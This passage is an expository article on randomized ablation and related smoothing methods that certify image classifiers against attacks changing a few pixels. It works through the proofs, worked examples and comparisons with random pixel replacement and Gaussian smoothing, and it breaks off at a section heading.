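# Randomized ablation certificates against attacks that change a few pixels

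## Pixel-count attacks and classifiers that vote over randomized images

Randomized ablation is a method for building image classifiers that resist an attacker who can alter a few pixels. It classifies many copies of an image, each showing only a small random set of the image's pixels, and returns the most common label. For many images, a short calculation then proves that an attacker cannot change this label by altering any set of pixels up to a certain size. *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) introduced the method. It belongs to the study of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a machine-learning system give a wrong answer.

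### Unlimited changes to a few pixels

In a sparse attack, also called an L0 attack, the attacker starts from an image that a classifier labels correctly and sets up to r pixels, adjacent or not, to any values the image format allows. The attack succeeds if the label changes. Such a description of what an attacker may do is called a threat model.

Most work on adversarial examples allows every pixel to change, but only slightly. Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, studied the extreme sparse case, r = 1, in which only one pixel may change. Their search kept 400 candidate changes, each consisting of two coordinates and a red, green and blue value. For up to 100 rounds, it combined old candidates into new ones and kept whichever pushed the network's output probabilities further towards an error. It used only these probabilities and no other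 information about the network. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, changing one pixel made the networks misclassify between 22.6% and 35.2% of the test images, depending on the network. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, it made AlexNet, an early network, misclassify 16% of the images.

Current attacks that change a few more pixels reduce the accuracy of ordinary networks to almost zero. In *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, Yan and Lau (2026) attacked a standard CIFAR-10 network with no defensive training. Changing up to five of an image's 1,024 pixels reduced its accuracy on the test images to about 6%, and changing up to ten reduced it to 0.1%. For a standard ImageNet network, changing up to 50 of 50,176 pixels (about 0.1% of the image) reduced accuracy to about 3%.

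### L0 distance, in pixels and in channels

The L0 distance between two images is the number of pixels at which they differ. Suppose an attacker changes an image of five grey pixels from (10, 200, 200, 35, 0) to (10, 0, 200, 36, 0). The second and fourth pixels differ, so the L0 distance is 2. Each counts as one, even though the second changed by 200 levels and the fourth by only one.

A colour pixel consists of three numbers, one each for the red, green and blue channels, so changes to an image can be counted in pixels or in channels. Suppose the five pixels are in colour, and the attacker changes all three channels of the second pixel and only the red channel of the fourth. The two images then differ in two pixels and in four channels. Levine and Feizi count each changed pixel once, however many of its channels change. *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed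 Classifiers* (Lee, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) treats each channel of an ImageNet picture as a separate feature, which gives 150,528 features rather than 50,176.

The difference between counting pixels and counting channels matters when comparing guarantees. An attacker who changes r pixels can change up to 3r channels, so a guarantee against 3r changed channels also covers r changed pixels. *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2020) uses this conversion to compare methods. A guarantee against two changed channels doesn't cover an attack that changes all three channels of one pixel. A guarantee against r changed pixels also covers r changed channels, because r channels belong to at most r pixels. Below, "L0 distance" and "changed pixels" refer to the number of pixels unless the number is labeled "channels".

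### Why a failed attack proves nothing

Attacking a classifier and counting the images that survive can overstate how safe it is. Lee and colleagues point out that a different search may succeed where one has failed.

Yan and Lau's measurements show that testing with only a gradient attack can overstate a network's robustness by more than a factor of two. They tested a CIFAR-10 network that had been trained against sparse attacks, and let each attack change 20 pixels. The first attack followed the gradient, the rate at which the network's output changes with each pixel value, and left about 75% of the test images correctly classified. A random search, which tries arbitrary changes and keeps those that help, left only 35%. Their own attack combines the two methods. Of the 2,000 test images, it broke 66 that had survived all the earlier attacks, which lowered the accuracy under all the attacks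 together to 31.9%. That figure is still only an upper bound on the network's robustness, and the next attack may lower it.

An attack cannot try every way of changing 20 pixels in a 1,024-pixel image, because there are about 5 × 10⁴¹ ways to choose the pixels, even before choosing their colours. Each of these attacks ran for 10,000 steps.

A certificate is a proof, for one classifier and one image, that no image within a stated distance receives a different label. It holds against attackers who know everything about the classifier and against attacks that nobody has invented yet. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) divides certification methods into exact and conservative ones. Exact methods decide whether a successful attack exists, but by 2019 nobody had made them work on networks with more than about 100,000 activations. Conservative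 methods either prove that no attack exists or give no answer, and they may give no answer even when the image is safe. A missing certificate from a conservative method is therefore no evidence of an attack, and a failed attack is no evidence of safety. The smallest number of pixels that changes an image's label is greater than the certified number and no greater than the number changed by the smallest successful attack found so far.

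### Randomized copies and votes

Randomized smoothing is a conservative method that does not analyze the network's inner workings. It uses an ordinary classifier, called the base classifier, to label many randomly damaged copies of an image. A label's vote share, p, is the probability that the base classifier gives that label to such a copy. The smoothed classifier returns the label with the largest vote share. Any certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, and the base classifier may be as fragile as before when it runs directly on the image.

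A toy example shows why a clear majority survives a small change. Suppose an image has five pixels and each copy shows exactly one of them, so there are five possible copies. The base classifier labels four copies "cat" and one "dog". If an attacker changes one pixel, the four copies that show other pixels are unchanged and keep their labels, so only one vote can move. At worst, "cat" still wins three to two. If the attacker changes two pixels, "dog" could win three to two. The four-to-one vote therefore guarantees that the label withstands any change to one pixel, but not every change to two. A unanimous vote would guarantee that it withstands any change to two pixels.

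The same reasoning works for realistic images. If the altered image and the original produce the same randomized copy in all but 10% of cases, no label's vote share can change by more than 10 percentage points. A label with 70% of the votes keeps at least 60% and still wins, but a label with 55% might fall to 45%, so it can't be certified on this evidence. For ablation, the 10% is the exposure probability Δ, the chance that a copy includes at least one changed pixel. A label with vote share p is safe when p − Δ is greater than one half. Running the base classifier on every possible copy is rarely feasible, so one samples thousands of copies and accepts a small chance α that the certificate is wrong.

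The method's great advantage is that the argument holds for any base classifier, including a network of any size. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues reported that smoothing was the only certified defence anyone had made work on full-resolution ImageNet. Smoothing lowers accuracy, however, because the base classifier has to recognize damaged pictures. Heavier randomization hides more of the attacker's changes but also more of the image. In the 2019 ImageNet experiments, the smoothed classifier correctly classified 67% of unaltered images at the lightest of three noise settings, 57% at the next and 44% at the heaviest.

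### Gaussian noise and Euclidean distance

Those settings refer to Gaussian noise: the randomization adds an independent, normally distributed number with standard deviation σ to every value in the image. The resulting certificate is in Euclidean distance (L2 distance), the square root of the sum of the squared changes. In its simplest form it guarantees a label with vote share p above one half against every change shorter than

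R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99 the radius R is 1.16, on a scale where each channel runs from 0 to 1.

This also gives a guarantee about pixels, though a poor one. A pixel that goes from black to white changes by 1 in each of three channels, a Euclidean distance of √3, or about 1.73. For r such pixels the distance is √(3r), so Jia and colleagues count a Gaussian certificate of radius √(3r) as covering r pixels. The certificate in the example, with 99% of the votes, does not cover one pixel. To cover one at σ = 0.5, the label would need more than 99.97% of the votes, and to cover five at σ = 1, about 99.995%.

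The waste arises because a Euclidean ball of radius √(3r) contains both the images that the sparse attacker can make and those in which every value has shifted a little, which the attacker cannot make. Noise strong enough to mask a full-strength change to one pixel also disturbs all the pixels the attacker left unchanged.

Jia and colleagues measured the remaining guarantee, using the best of five noise levels for each number of changed pixels. On CIFAR-10, Gaussian smoothing gave a correct and guaranteed label to 11.8% of 500 test images against one changed pixel and to none against four. Ablation reached 70.4% against one pixel. On ImageNet, Gaussian smoothing reached 22.6% against one pixel and zero against five.

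Gaussian noise gives stronger guarantees when changes are counted in channels rather than pixels, because a single channel can change by at most 1. Even so, Lee and colleagues found that on ImageNet it certified 37.2% of images against one changed channel, while their own scheme, designed for L0 distance, certified 53.8%.

### Radius, accuracy and median

The experiments use three main measures. The certified radius of an image is the largest r for which the method proves that changing up to r pixels does not change the prediction. The certified accuracy at r is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly and that have a certified radius of at least r. At r = 0, this is the share of test images that are labeled correctly and that the method can certify at all. The median certified radius is the largest r at which certified accuracy is at least 50%.

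If a smoothed classifier mislabels an image by a wide margin, the calculation would prove only that the error is stable, which is of no use. Levine and Feizi therefore count misclassified images as minus infinity when they take the median certified radius. They illustrate this with five images, two of which the classifier gets wrong, while the other three have certified radii of 1, 2 and 3. Certified accuracy is 60% at r = 0 and r = 1, 40% at r = 2, 20% at r = 3 and zero beyond that. The median certified radius is 1, the middle value of (−∞, −∞, 1, 2, 3). Leaving out the two misclassified images would raise it to 2.

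This convention makes the median a harsh measure when accuracy is low. If a classifier is right on 55% of the images, its median certified radius is the radius that 50 of every 55 correct images reach, so the weakest tenth or so of its correct answers determine this radius. A classifier that is right on fewer than half of the images has no median radius, however strong its guarantees on the images it gets right.

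### The two schemes

Two groups published randomizations designed for L0 distance within half a year of each other, both starting from the Gaussian method of Cohen and colleagues. In June 2019, Lee and colleagues proposed random pixel replacement, also known as discrete noise. It keeps each value in the image with probability κ, the keep probability, and otherwise replaces it with a different value chosen uniformly at random. A value is a pixel in a black-and-white image and one channel of a pixel in a colour image.

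Levine and Feizi followed in November 2019 with randomized ablation. For each copy, the method keeps a uniformly random set of exactly k of the image's d pixels and replaces the rest with the symbol NULL, which means "no information here" and is distinct from every real colour, including black. The ratio k/d is the retained fraction, and d is 784 for MNIST (handwritten digits in grey), 1,024 for CIFAR-10 and 50,176 for ImageNet at 224 by 224. Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran had proposed hiding random pixels earlier that year, as Levine and Feizi acknowledge, but as a practical defence without a proof.

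Both κ and k/d set how much of the original image is kept, but the base classifier receives different information under the two methods. Ablation leaves only genuine pixels visible and marks where the others were removed. Random pixel replacement produces a full image in which the false values are unmarked, so the base classifier has to infer from the image alone which pixels are genuine. The proofs also differ. The ablation proof needs only the exposure probability Δ, while the proof for random pixel replacement compares how likely each possible copy is under the original image and under the altered one.

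## Proof of the ablation certificate

The certificate depends on one inequality, which limits how much an attacker who changes r pixels can change any label's vote share. Levine and Feizi proved the inequality with elementary probability. Jia and colleagues later proved that, for the winning label, the resulting guarantee is the strongest possible from the vote shares alone.

### Drawing pixels, hiding the rest, voting

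Let x be an image with d pixels, and let T be a set of k pixel positions drawn at random without replacement. There are C(d, k) ways to choose k positions out of d, and each is equally likely. Let x_T be the copy of x that keeps the pixels at the positions in T and has NULL everywhere else. For example, if x is the five grey pixels (10, 200, 200, 35, 0) and T = {4, 5}, then x_T is (NULL, NULL, NULL, 35, 0). In a colour image, NULL replaces all three channels of a pixel.

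Write f for the base classifier. In this notation, the vote share of label i is

p_i(x) = the probability, over the random draw of T, that f(x_T) = i.

The proof needs two properties of this procedure. The draw of T does not depend on the image, so an attacker who changes the image cannot influence which positions stay visible. The copy x_T also contains no information about the hidden pixels, so the output of f cannot depend on them. The proof assumes nothing else about f. An implementation can easily break the second property. For example, if a program rescaled the image by its average brightness before hiding pixels, one changed pixel would alter every copy and the certificate would be invalid.

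### How far a vote share can move

Let x′ be the altered image, and let D be the set of at most r positions where x and x′ differ. We compare the votes on x and x′ for the same T.

1. Suppose T contains no position from D. Then x and x′ agree at every visible position and have NULL at every other, so x_T and x′_T are the same copy. Since f receives the same input, it returns the same label.

2. Split each vote share according to whether T touches D:

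   p_i(x) = P(f(x_T) = i and T misses D) + P(f(x_T) = i and T touches D)

   p_i(x′) = P(f(x′_T) = i and T misses D) + P(f(x′_T) = i and T touches D)

   By step 1, the two terms with "T misses D" are equal.

3. Subtract one line from the other. The equal terms cancel, which leaves

   p_i(x′) − p_i(x) = P(f(x′_T) = i and T touches D) − P(f(x_T) = i and T touches D).

4. Each probability on the right is at least 0 and at most P(T touches D). Their difference therefore lies between −P(T touches D) and +P(T touches D).

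5. It remains to calculate P(T touches D). If D has exactly r members, then C(d − r, k) of the C(d, k) possible sets avoid it, so the probability is

   Δ = 1 − C(d − r, k) / C(d, k).

   If D has fewer than r members, more sets avoid it and the probability is smaller.

So |p_i(x′) − p_i(x)| ≤ Δ for every label i and every altered image x′ within L0 distance r of x. The bound does not depend on which pixels change or by how much.

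For calculation it helps to write the ratio in Δ as a product:

C(d − r, k) / C(d, k) = (d − k)/d × (d − k − 1)/(d − 1) × … × (d − k − r + 1)/(d − r + 1).

Each factor is the probability that one changed pixel is hidden, given that the earlier ones are. For the first pixel this is (d − k)/d, because d − k of the d positions are hidden. If the first is hidden, d − k − 1 of the remaining d − 1 positions are hidden, so the second factor is (d − k − 1)/(d − 1), and so on for all r changed pixels.

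### The majority condition and the runner-up condition

Suppose label A wins the vote on x with share p_A. The inequality guarantees it a share of at least p_A − Δ on any altered image within distance r, which gives the condition stated earlier:

p_A − Δ > 1/2.

Call this the majority condition. It uses only the share of the winning label.

The runner-up condition also uses the share p_B of the label in second place. Every label other than A starts with at most p_B and gains at most Δ, so A stays ahead if

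p_A − Δ > p_B + Δ,

or equivalently if the lead p_A − p_B exceeds 2Δ.

When the shares are known exactly, the runner-up condition certifies every image that the majority condition certifies. The runner-up cannot have more than 1 − p_A of the votes, so if p_A exceeds 1/2 + Δ, the lead is at least 2p_A − 1, which exceeds 2Δ. The conditions are identical when there are only two labels, but the runner-up condition certifies more whenever the losing votes are split among several labels.

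If one label has 82% of the votes on an MNIST digit with k = 45 and the strongest rival has 5%, the majority condition certifies six changed pixels. It requires Δ to be below 0.82 − 0.5 = 0.32, and Δ is 0.299 at r = 6 and 0.340 at r = 7. The runner-up condition certifies eight, because the lead of 0.77 exceeds 2Δ, which is 0.756 at r = 8.

The difference is greater when no label has a majority, which can easily happen with ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Suppose the leading label has 45% of the votes, the next has 10%, and each copy shows k = 1,000 of the 50,176 pixels. The majority condition certifies nothing, while the runner-up condition certifies the prediction against nine changed pixels.

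In practice nobody knows the shares exactly. Levine and Feizi used the majority condition in their experiments. The runner-up condition needs upper estimates of every rival's share that are all valid at once, and Levine and Feizi note that these estimates can become loose when there are many classes. Replacing p_B with 1 − p_A avoids this problem, but it turns the runner-up condition back into the majority condition.

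### Five pixels, then 784

With d = 5 and k = 2 one can list all ten copies. They show the position pairs

{1,2}, {1,3}, {1,4}, {1,5}, {2,3}, {2,4}, {2,5}, {3,4}, {3,5} and {4,5}.

If the attacker changes pixel 2, four copies show it and six do not, so Δ = 1 − 6/10 = 0.4. Δ is the same whichever pixel the attacker changes. The majority condition requires a share above 0.9, which with ten copies means a unanimous vote. At r = 2, only three pairs avoid both changed pixels, so Δ = 0.7 and even a unanimous vote is not enough.

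For MNIST, d = 784. With k = 45, each changed pixel is visible in 45/784, or 5.7%, of the copies. If no copy ever showed two changed pixels, eight of them would expose 45.9% of the copies. Some copies do show two or more, so the true figure is lower:

Δ = 1 − (739/784 × 738/783 × … × 732/777) ≈ 0.378.

The majority condition therefore certifies a label against eight changed pixels only if the label's vote share is above 0.878. The attacker can change 378 of every 1,000 copies, and more than 500 of the other 622 must vote for the label.

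Certifying a ninth pixel multiplies the product by 731/776, which raises Δ to 0.414 and the required share to 0.914. So an image whose label has 90% of the votes has a certified radius of exactly 8 under the majority condition. The first changed pixel raises the required share by 0.057 and the ninth by only 0.036, because many of the copies that show the ninth pixel already show another changed one. The required share still rises towards 1, and once Δ reaches one half, no vote can satisfy either condition.

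### Keeping each pixel independently

A simpler way to build a copy is to toss a biased coin for each pixel, keeping it with probability q and hiding it otherwise. Steps 1 to 4 of the proof carry over unchanged, because the coins do not depend on the image. Only the count in step 5 changes. A given changed pixel is hidden with probability 1 − q, and the coins are independent, so all r changed pixels are hidden with probability (1 − q)^r. The exposure probability is therefore

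Δ = 1 − (1 − q)^r.

Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues (2023, *Randomized Message-Interception Smoothing*) derived this formula for graphs, where an attacker controls all the features of a few nodes and the method hides whole nodes at random. They also proved that for r > 1 it gives a smaller Δ than keeping exactly k out of d, if q = k/d so that both keep the same number on average. This is because every factor after the first in the product formula for keeping exactly k, such as (d − k − 1)/(d − 1), is smaller than (d − k)/d, the factor that the independent version uses r times.

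For an MNIST-sized image, the difference is tiny. The table gives Δ and the share that the majority condition requires for k = 45 and for q = 45/784.

| Changed pixels r | Δ, exactly 45 kept | Share needed | Δ, each kept with probability 45/784 | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0574 | 0.5574 | 0.0574 | 0.5574 |
| 4 | 0.2109 | 0.7109 | 0.2106 | 0.7106 |
| 8 | 0.3782 | 0.8782 | 0.3768 | 0.8768 |
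| 9 | 0.4142 | 0.9142 | 0.4126 | 0.9126 |

The difference between keeping a fixed number of nodes and keeping each node independently looks large for small inputs. Scholten and colleagues give an example with ten nodes, one of which is kept on average. Keeping exactly one node gives Δ = r/10, which stays below one half up to r = 4. Keeping each node independently with probability 1/10 gives Δ = 1 − 0.9^r, which stays below one half up to r = 6.

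Comparing Δ alone favors the independent version too much, however, because the vote shares also change. With ten items and q = 0.1, a copy is empty with probability 0.9^10, or about 35%. Δ is smaller because the attacker cannot change an empty copy, but an empty copy also contains no evidence about the input, so the base classifier has to give all empty copies the same label. To certify r = 6, a label needs more than 96.8% of the votes, so it must be the label that empty copies receive. Any other label has at most 65% of the votes and can be certified against at most one change, whereas keeping exactly one item allows any label to reach r = 4.

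Scholten and colleagues report stronger guarantees from the independent version in their graph experiments too. In the comparison they plot, the network's input is never empty because it also includes the target node's own features, unhidden, on the assumption that the attacker does not control that node. For images, empty copies stop being a problem as d grows. With q = 45/784, an empty MNIST copy practically never occurs, and the number of visible pixels varies around 45 with a standard deviation of about 6.5.

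### Why vote shares alone cannot certify more

Although the proof of the inequality is short, Jia and colleagues showed that the resulting certificate is tight. This means that no valid method can certify a larger radius for the top label using only the vote shares and assuming nothing about the base classifier.

They begin by sorting the copies according to which image can produce them. Suppose x and x′ differ in exactly r pixels.

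- Clean-only copies show at least one changed pixel with its original value. The original image produces such a copy with probability Δ, the altered image never.
- Altered-only copies show at least one changed pixel with its new value. The altered image produces such a copy with probability Δ, the original never.
- Shared copies show none of the changed pixels. Either image produces one with probability 1 − Δ, and each individual shared copy has the same probability, 1/C(d, k), under both.

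The likelihood ratio of a copy is its probability under the original image divided by its probability under the altered one. It takes only three values: infinity for clean-only copies, zero for altered-only copies and one for shared copies.

The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from the theory of statistical tests, then identifies the worst case. Suppose the base classifier assigns a label to a set of copies with total probability p under the original image. Among all such sets, the one with the smallest probability under the altered image takes copies in order of their likelihood ratio (original to altered), highest first. The worst-case classifier therefore assigns the label to the clean-only copies first. These have total probability Δ under the original image and zero under the altered one. The remaining p − Δ comes from shared copies, which have the same probability under both images.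 The label's probability under the altered image is therefore exactly p − Δ, the lower bound from the counting argument. If p is smaller than Δ, it may be zero. Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing*, did the same calculation for independent selection and derived the majority condition with Δ = 1 − (1 − q)^r.

A concrete base classifier shows the bound being met. Take the five-pixel image (10, 200, 200, 35, 0) with k = 2, and let the attacker change pixel 2 from 200 to 0. Define f* as follows:

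- If the copy shows pixel 2 with the value 200, answer "cat". There are four such copies.
- If the copy shows pixel 2 with the value 0, answer "dog". There are four of these, and only the altered image produces them.
- Of the six copies that hide pixel 2, answer "cat" for four and "dog" for two.

On the original image "cat" wins by eight votes to two, and on the altered image "dog" wins by six to four. Each label's share of the vote has changed by 0.4, the full Δ. If f* answered "cat" for five of the six shared copies, the vote would go from nine to one for "cat" to a five-five tie. Only a unanimous vote on the original image guarantees that "cat" still wins on the altered one, by six to four in the worst case, so the majority condition requires unanimity here.

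The general construction of Jia and colleagues follows the same pattern. The worst-case classifier assigns the winning label to all clean-only copies and to enough shared copies to bring its total probability to p_A. It assigns the runner-up label to shared copies with total probability p_B and to every altered-only copy. Enough shared copies are always available for the runner-up, because those not assigned to the winner have total probability 1 − p_A, which is at least p_B. The classifier divides the remaining copies of the original image among the other labels. On the original image, it has exactly the observed shares. On the altered image, the winner has p_A − Δ and the runner-up has p_B + Δ.

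Now let r be one more than the certified radius. The runner-up condition fails at r, so p_A − Δ ≤ p_B + Δ, and the label loses its lead or ties. Any method that certified r from the shares would be wrong about this classifier. For example, on MNIST with k = 45, if a label has 90% of the votes and a rival has the other 10%, the certified radius is 8. There is a base classifier with exactly these shares for which changing nine pixels can reduce the label to 48.6% and raise the rival to 51.4%.

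The majority condition is also tight if we know only p_A, because the rival might hold all the remaining votes. The runner-up condition certifies more only because it uses more information.

The likelihood-ratio argument gives one small improvement over the counting argument. A vote share is always a whole number of copies divided by C(d, k), so Jia and colleagues round a lower estimate of the winner's share up to the next possible value, and an upper estimate of a rival's share down. With ten copies, for example, a label known to have at least 83% of the votes must have at least nine of them. For images the rounding makes almost no difference, since an MNIST image with k = 45 has more than 10⁷³ possible copies, and Jia and colleagues found negligible differences on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (2024) describes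 their analysis as giving a tighter certificate than the counting argument, but for the top label the two formulas differ only by this rounding. The likelihood-ratio argument matters for predictions of several labels at once, where one has to bound the shares of a group of labels jointly.

### How far a real classifier is from the worst case

The classifier f* is built for one particular image and one particular alteration. Whenever a certain pixel is visible in the copy, f* chooses its answer only by checking whether that pixel has its original value. We have no reason to expect a network trained on ablated digits to behave like this, but we cannot rule it out from the vote shares alone.

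The MNIST figures illustrate how pessimistic the assumption is. With k = 45 and eight changed pixels, 37.8% of the copies show at least one changed pixel, and the bound assumes the attacker wins all of them. About four out of five of those copies show exactly one changed pixel, alongside 44 unchanged ones. If the base classifier ignored the changed pixel in half of these cases, the attacker could win at most 22.5% of the copies, and the true radius would be larger than the certified one. The proof cannot use this because the certificate is designed to work without any guarantee about how f responds to changed pixels.

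Tightness therefore means that certifying a larger radius requires a different randomization or more information about the base classifier or the attacker. Jia and colleagues leave using information about the base classifier to future work. Even a tight certificate can have a radius much smaller than the smallest successful attack on a given network.

For graphs, Scholten and colleagues have done this by using the structure of the network. A graph neural network labels a node from messages that travel along the edges through a fixed number of layers. Their method hides nodes and deletes edges at random, and their Δ is the probability that at least one message from an altered node reaches the node in question. Messages from more distant nodes are more likely to be interrupted, so the guarantee is stronger against distant attackers. If a graph has no edges, changing the other nodes cannot affect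 a node's label. The ablation certificate does not reflect this, because its Δ depends only on how many nodes there are, how many stay visible and how many the attacker controls. The same approach does not work for an ordinary image classifier, since any visible pixel may affect its answer.

Hiding a pixel protects against any new value it might take, which is more than necessary if the attacker can only change it slightly. The hierarchical method of Scholten and colleagues instead adds Gaussian noise to randomly selected pixels and passes their locations to the base classifier. The proof again sets aside Δ, the probability that at least one altered pixel receives no noise. In the remaining copies, every altered pixel is noisy, so the existing Gaussian certificate applies to those r pixels, starting from the share (p − Δ)/(1 − Δ). Multiplying its result by 1 − Δ gives the label's guaranteed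 share under attack.

If the noise is strong enough to erase the selected pixels completely, the guaranteed share is p − Δ and the method reduces to ablation. Weaker noise gives a smaller guaranteed share for the same p, but it leaves more of the image recognizable and so may raise p. Against attackers who change at most three pixels of a CIFAR-10 image, by a total Euclidean distance of at most 0.35, Scholten and colleagues found that the method gave better combinations of accuracy and certified accuracy than either ablation or ordinary Gaussian smoothing.

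## Proof of the certificate for random pixel replacement

The ablation proof is short because every copy either shows a changed pixel or is equally likely under both images. Random pixel replacement does not allow this split because it puts other pixel values where ablation puts NULL, and such a value may by chance restore what the attacker removed or match what the attacker inserted. The altered image can therefore produce any copy that the original can, but the probability may differ. The certificate of Lee and colleagues depends on how much these probabilities differ.

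### Replacement without a marker

Suppose each value in an image can take K + 1 levels, so K = 1 for a black-and-white pixel and K = 255 for one channel of an ordinary colour photograph. A value keeps its level with probability κ, independently of the others, and so takes each of the K other levels with probability

β = (1 − κ)/K.

With κ = 0.8, a black-and-white pixel flips in 20% of copies. With κ = 0.1, a colour channel keeps its value in 10% of copies and takes each of the 255 other values in about 0.35%. For colour images, r here is the number of changed channels.

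For one position that the attacker has changed, the table gives the probability of each value a copy can show there. The last column is the likelihood ratio of the original image to the altered one.

| The copy shows | Original image | Altered image | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| the original value | κ | β | κ/β |
| some other value | 1 − κ − β | 1 − κ − β | 1 |
| the attacker's value | β | κ | β/κ |

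Both images give the same probabilities at positions the attacker did not change, so the ratio there is 1. Because the positions are independent, the ratio for a whole copy is the product of the ratios at the changed positions. Unlike under ablation, this ratio is always positive and finite.

### Finding the worst classifier

Lee and colleagues pose the certificate as a minimization over base classifiers. Let p be the label's vote share on the original image, and let ρ(p) be the lowest share the label can have on the altered image under any base classifier that gives it exactly p on the original. The real base classifier meets this condition, so the label's share on the altered image is at least ρ(p). If ρ(p) is above one half, the label still wins the vote on the altered image.

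The set of candidates is enormous, but the problem has a simple solution.

1. Group the copies into regions, so that all copies in a region have the same likelihood ratio η. If the classifier gives the label to part of a region, and that part has probability m under the original image, it has probability m/η under the altered one. It does not matter which copies make up the part.
2. The classifier must collect a total probability of p under the original image. Each unit it collects in a region adds 1/η to the label's share on the altered image, so units are cheapest where η is highest.
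3. Sort the regions by η, highest first. Give the label to whole regions until the next one would overshoot p, and then to just enough of that region to reach p.

The result is

ρ(p) = (altered-image probability of the full regions) + (p − original-image probability of the full regions)/η*,

where η* is the ratio of the partly filled region. No other classifier does better. Any rival with the same p must have moved some probability out of regions with a ratio of at least η* and into regions with a ratio of at most η*. Each unit it moved costs at least as much in the new place as in the old.

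This proof uses the same Neyman–Pearson argument as the ablation proof, but with more regions. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a fractional knapsack problem, in which one packs items in order of value per unit of weight and takes only as much of the last item as fits. Taking part of an item is necessary because many randomized copies have the same likelihood ratio. Gaussian noise produces no such ties, so a single threshold on the ratio is enough.

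### One changed value, worked twice

Suppose the attacker flips one pixel of a black-and-white image, with κ = 0.8 and so β = 0.2. The pixel has no third value, so there are only two regions. Copies that show the original value at that pixel have probability 0.8 under the original image and 0.2 under the altered one, a ratio of 4. Copies that show the attacker's value have probabilities 0.2 and 0.8, a ratio of 1/4.

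What share does a label need? The worst classifier fills the first region, which uses 0.8 of the original votes and secures only 0.2 of the altered ones. The label needs another 0.3 to reach one half. These must come from the second region, where 0.3 of the altered votes correspond to 0.3 × 1/4 = 0.075 of the original ones. The required share is therefore

0.8 + 0.075 = 0.875.

Now take a colour channel with 256 levels and κ = 0.1. The first region has probability κ under the original image and β under the altered one, so filling it secures almost nothing, about 0.0035. The next region holds the copies that show some other value. It has ratio 1 and contains about 90% of all copies under either image. The label takes the missing 0.5 − β from there at face value, and the required share is

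κ + (0.5 − β) = 0.5 + κ − β ≈ 0.596.

Levine and Feizi quote the same 0.596 in their comparison of the two schemes. The formula holds when κ is at most one half. For larger κ, the region with ratio 1 is too small to supply the missing votes, so the greedy rule gives 1 − β/(2κ), which is 0.875 in the black-and-white case.

### Where a bound on differences falls short

One could instead subtract a fixed bound from p, as in the ablation proof. When one value changes, the probability of any set of copies differs between the two images by at most κ − β (this largest difference is called the total variation distance). A label would then be safe if p − (κ − β) exceeded one half.

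With 256 levels and κ = 0.1, this gives exactly the same answer as the greedy rule. In the black-and-white case it cannot certify anything, because κ − β = 0.6 and the label would need 110% of the votes, while the greedy rule requires 87.5%.

The bound is correct, and a label with exactly 80% of the votes can fall by the full 0.6, to 20%. But a label with 96% can fall only to 20% + 4 × 16% = 84%, because at least 16 points of its share come from copies that are four times as common under the altered image. Subtracting a fixed 0.6 ignores this gain.

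Ablation has no such gain to ignore. The copies left after the clean-only ones all have ratio 1, so simple subtraction is exact. In general, subtraction is exact when the vote share runs out among copies with ratio 1, which usually happens with many levels and a small κ.

This also means that the lack of a marker has little effect on the arithmetic of the certificate. For ImageNet's 150,528 channel values, ablation with 14,521 values visible also requires a share of 0.596 to certify against one changed value, and random pixel replacement at κ = 0.1 keeps 15,053 values on average. The disadvantage is that the base classifier can learn less from each copy. Levine and Feizi calculated this in bits, assuming for simplicity that all images are equally likely. An ablated copy contains 8 bits for each visible value, 116,168 in total. A copy with random replacements contains about 50,590, less than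 half, although it keeps slightly more genuine values. Levine and Feizi acknowledge that photographs are far from uniformly random, so these figures illustrate the disadvantage but don't measure it for real images.

### Only the number of changes matters

Lee and colleagues show that the minimization needs to be solved for only one altered image, instead of every image the attacker could produce. The probabilities κ and β do not depend on which level a value has, so renaming the levels at each position does not change the problem. The positions are independent and follow the same rule, so reordering them does not change it either. Every pair of images that differ in r values is therefore equivalent to one standard pair, in which the original is all zeros and the altered image has ones in its first r places.

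An attack on fewer than r values is no stronger, because a classifier's output can depend on only some of r changed values. The certificate therefore needs only one number for each r, the required share, which is the value of p at which ρ(p) equals one half. These numbers can be calculated once and reused for every image. An image's certified radius is the largest r whose required share is below its p.

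The required share is below 1 at every radius, whereas under ablation even a unanimous vote fails to certify once Δ reaches one half. But with random replacement, every possible image has some chance of appearing as a copy, so a base classifier that gave all possible copies the same label would give that label to every image.

To calculate the required shares, Lee and colleagues sorted copies by u, the number of values that differ from the original image, and v, the number that differ from the altered image. A copy with counts (u, v) has probability κ^(d−u)·β^u under the original image and κ^(d−v)·β^v under the altered one, where d is now the number of values in an image. The ratio of the first probability to the second is (κ/β)^(v−u).

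It remains to count the copies with each pair (u, v). Suppose i of the d − r untouched positions have a false value. That can happen in C(d − r, i)·K^i ways, and each such position adds one to both u and v. Among the r changed positions, suppose j show neither the original nor the attacker's value, which leaves K − 1 possibilities for each. Then u − i − j show the attacker's value and v − i − j the original one. The three groups must add up to r, so j = u + v − 2i − r. The number of ways to arrange them is

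r! / ((u − i − j)! (v − i − j)! j!) × (K − 1)^j.

Multiplying the two counts and summing over i gives the size of the region. Multiplying that size by the probability of a single copy gives the region's probability. The greedy rule then computes the certificate from the region probabilities.

### From four days to milliseconds

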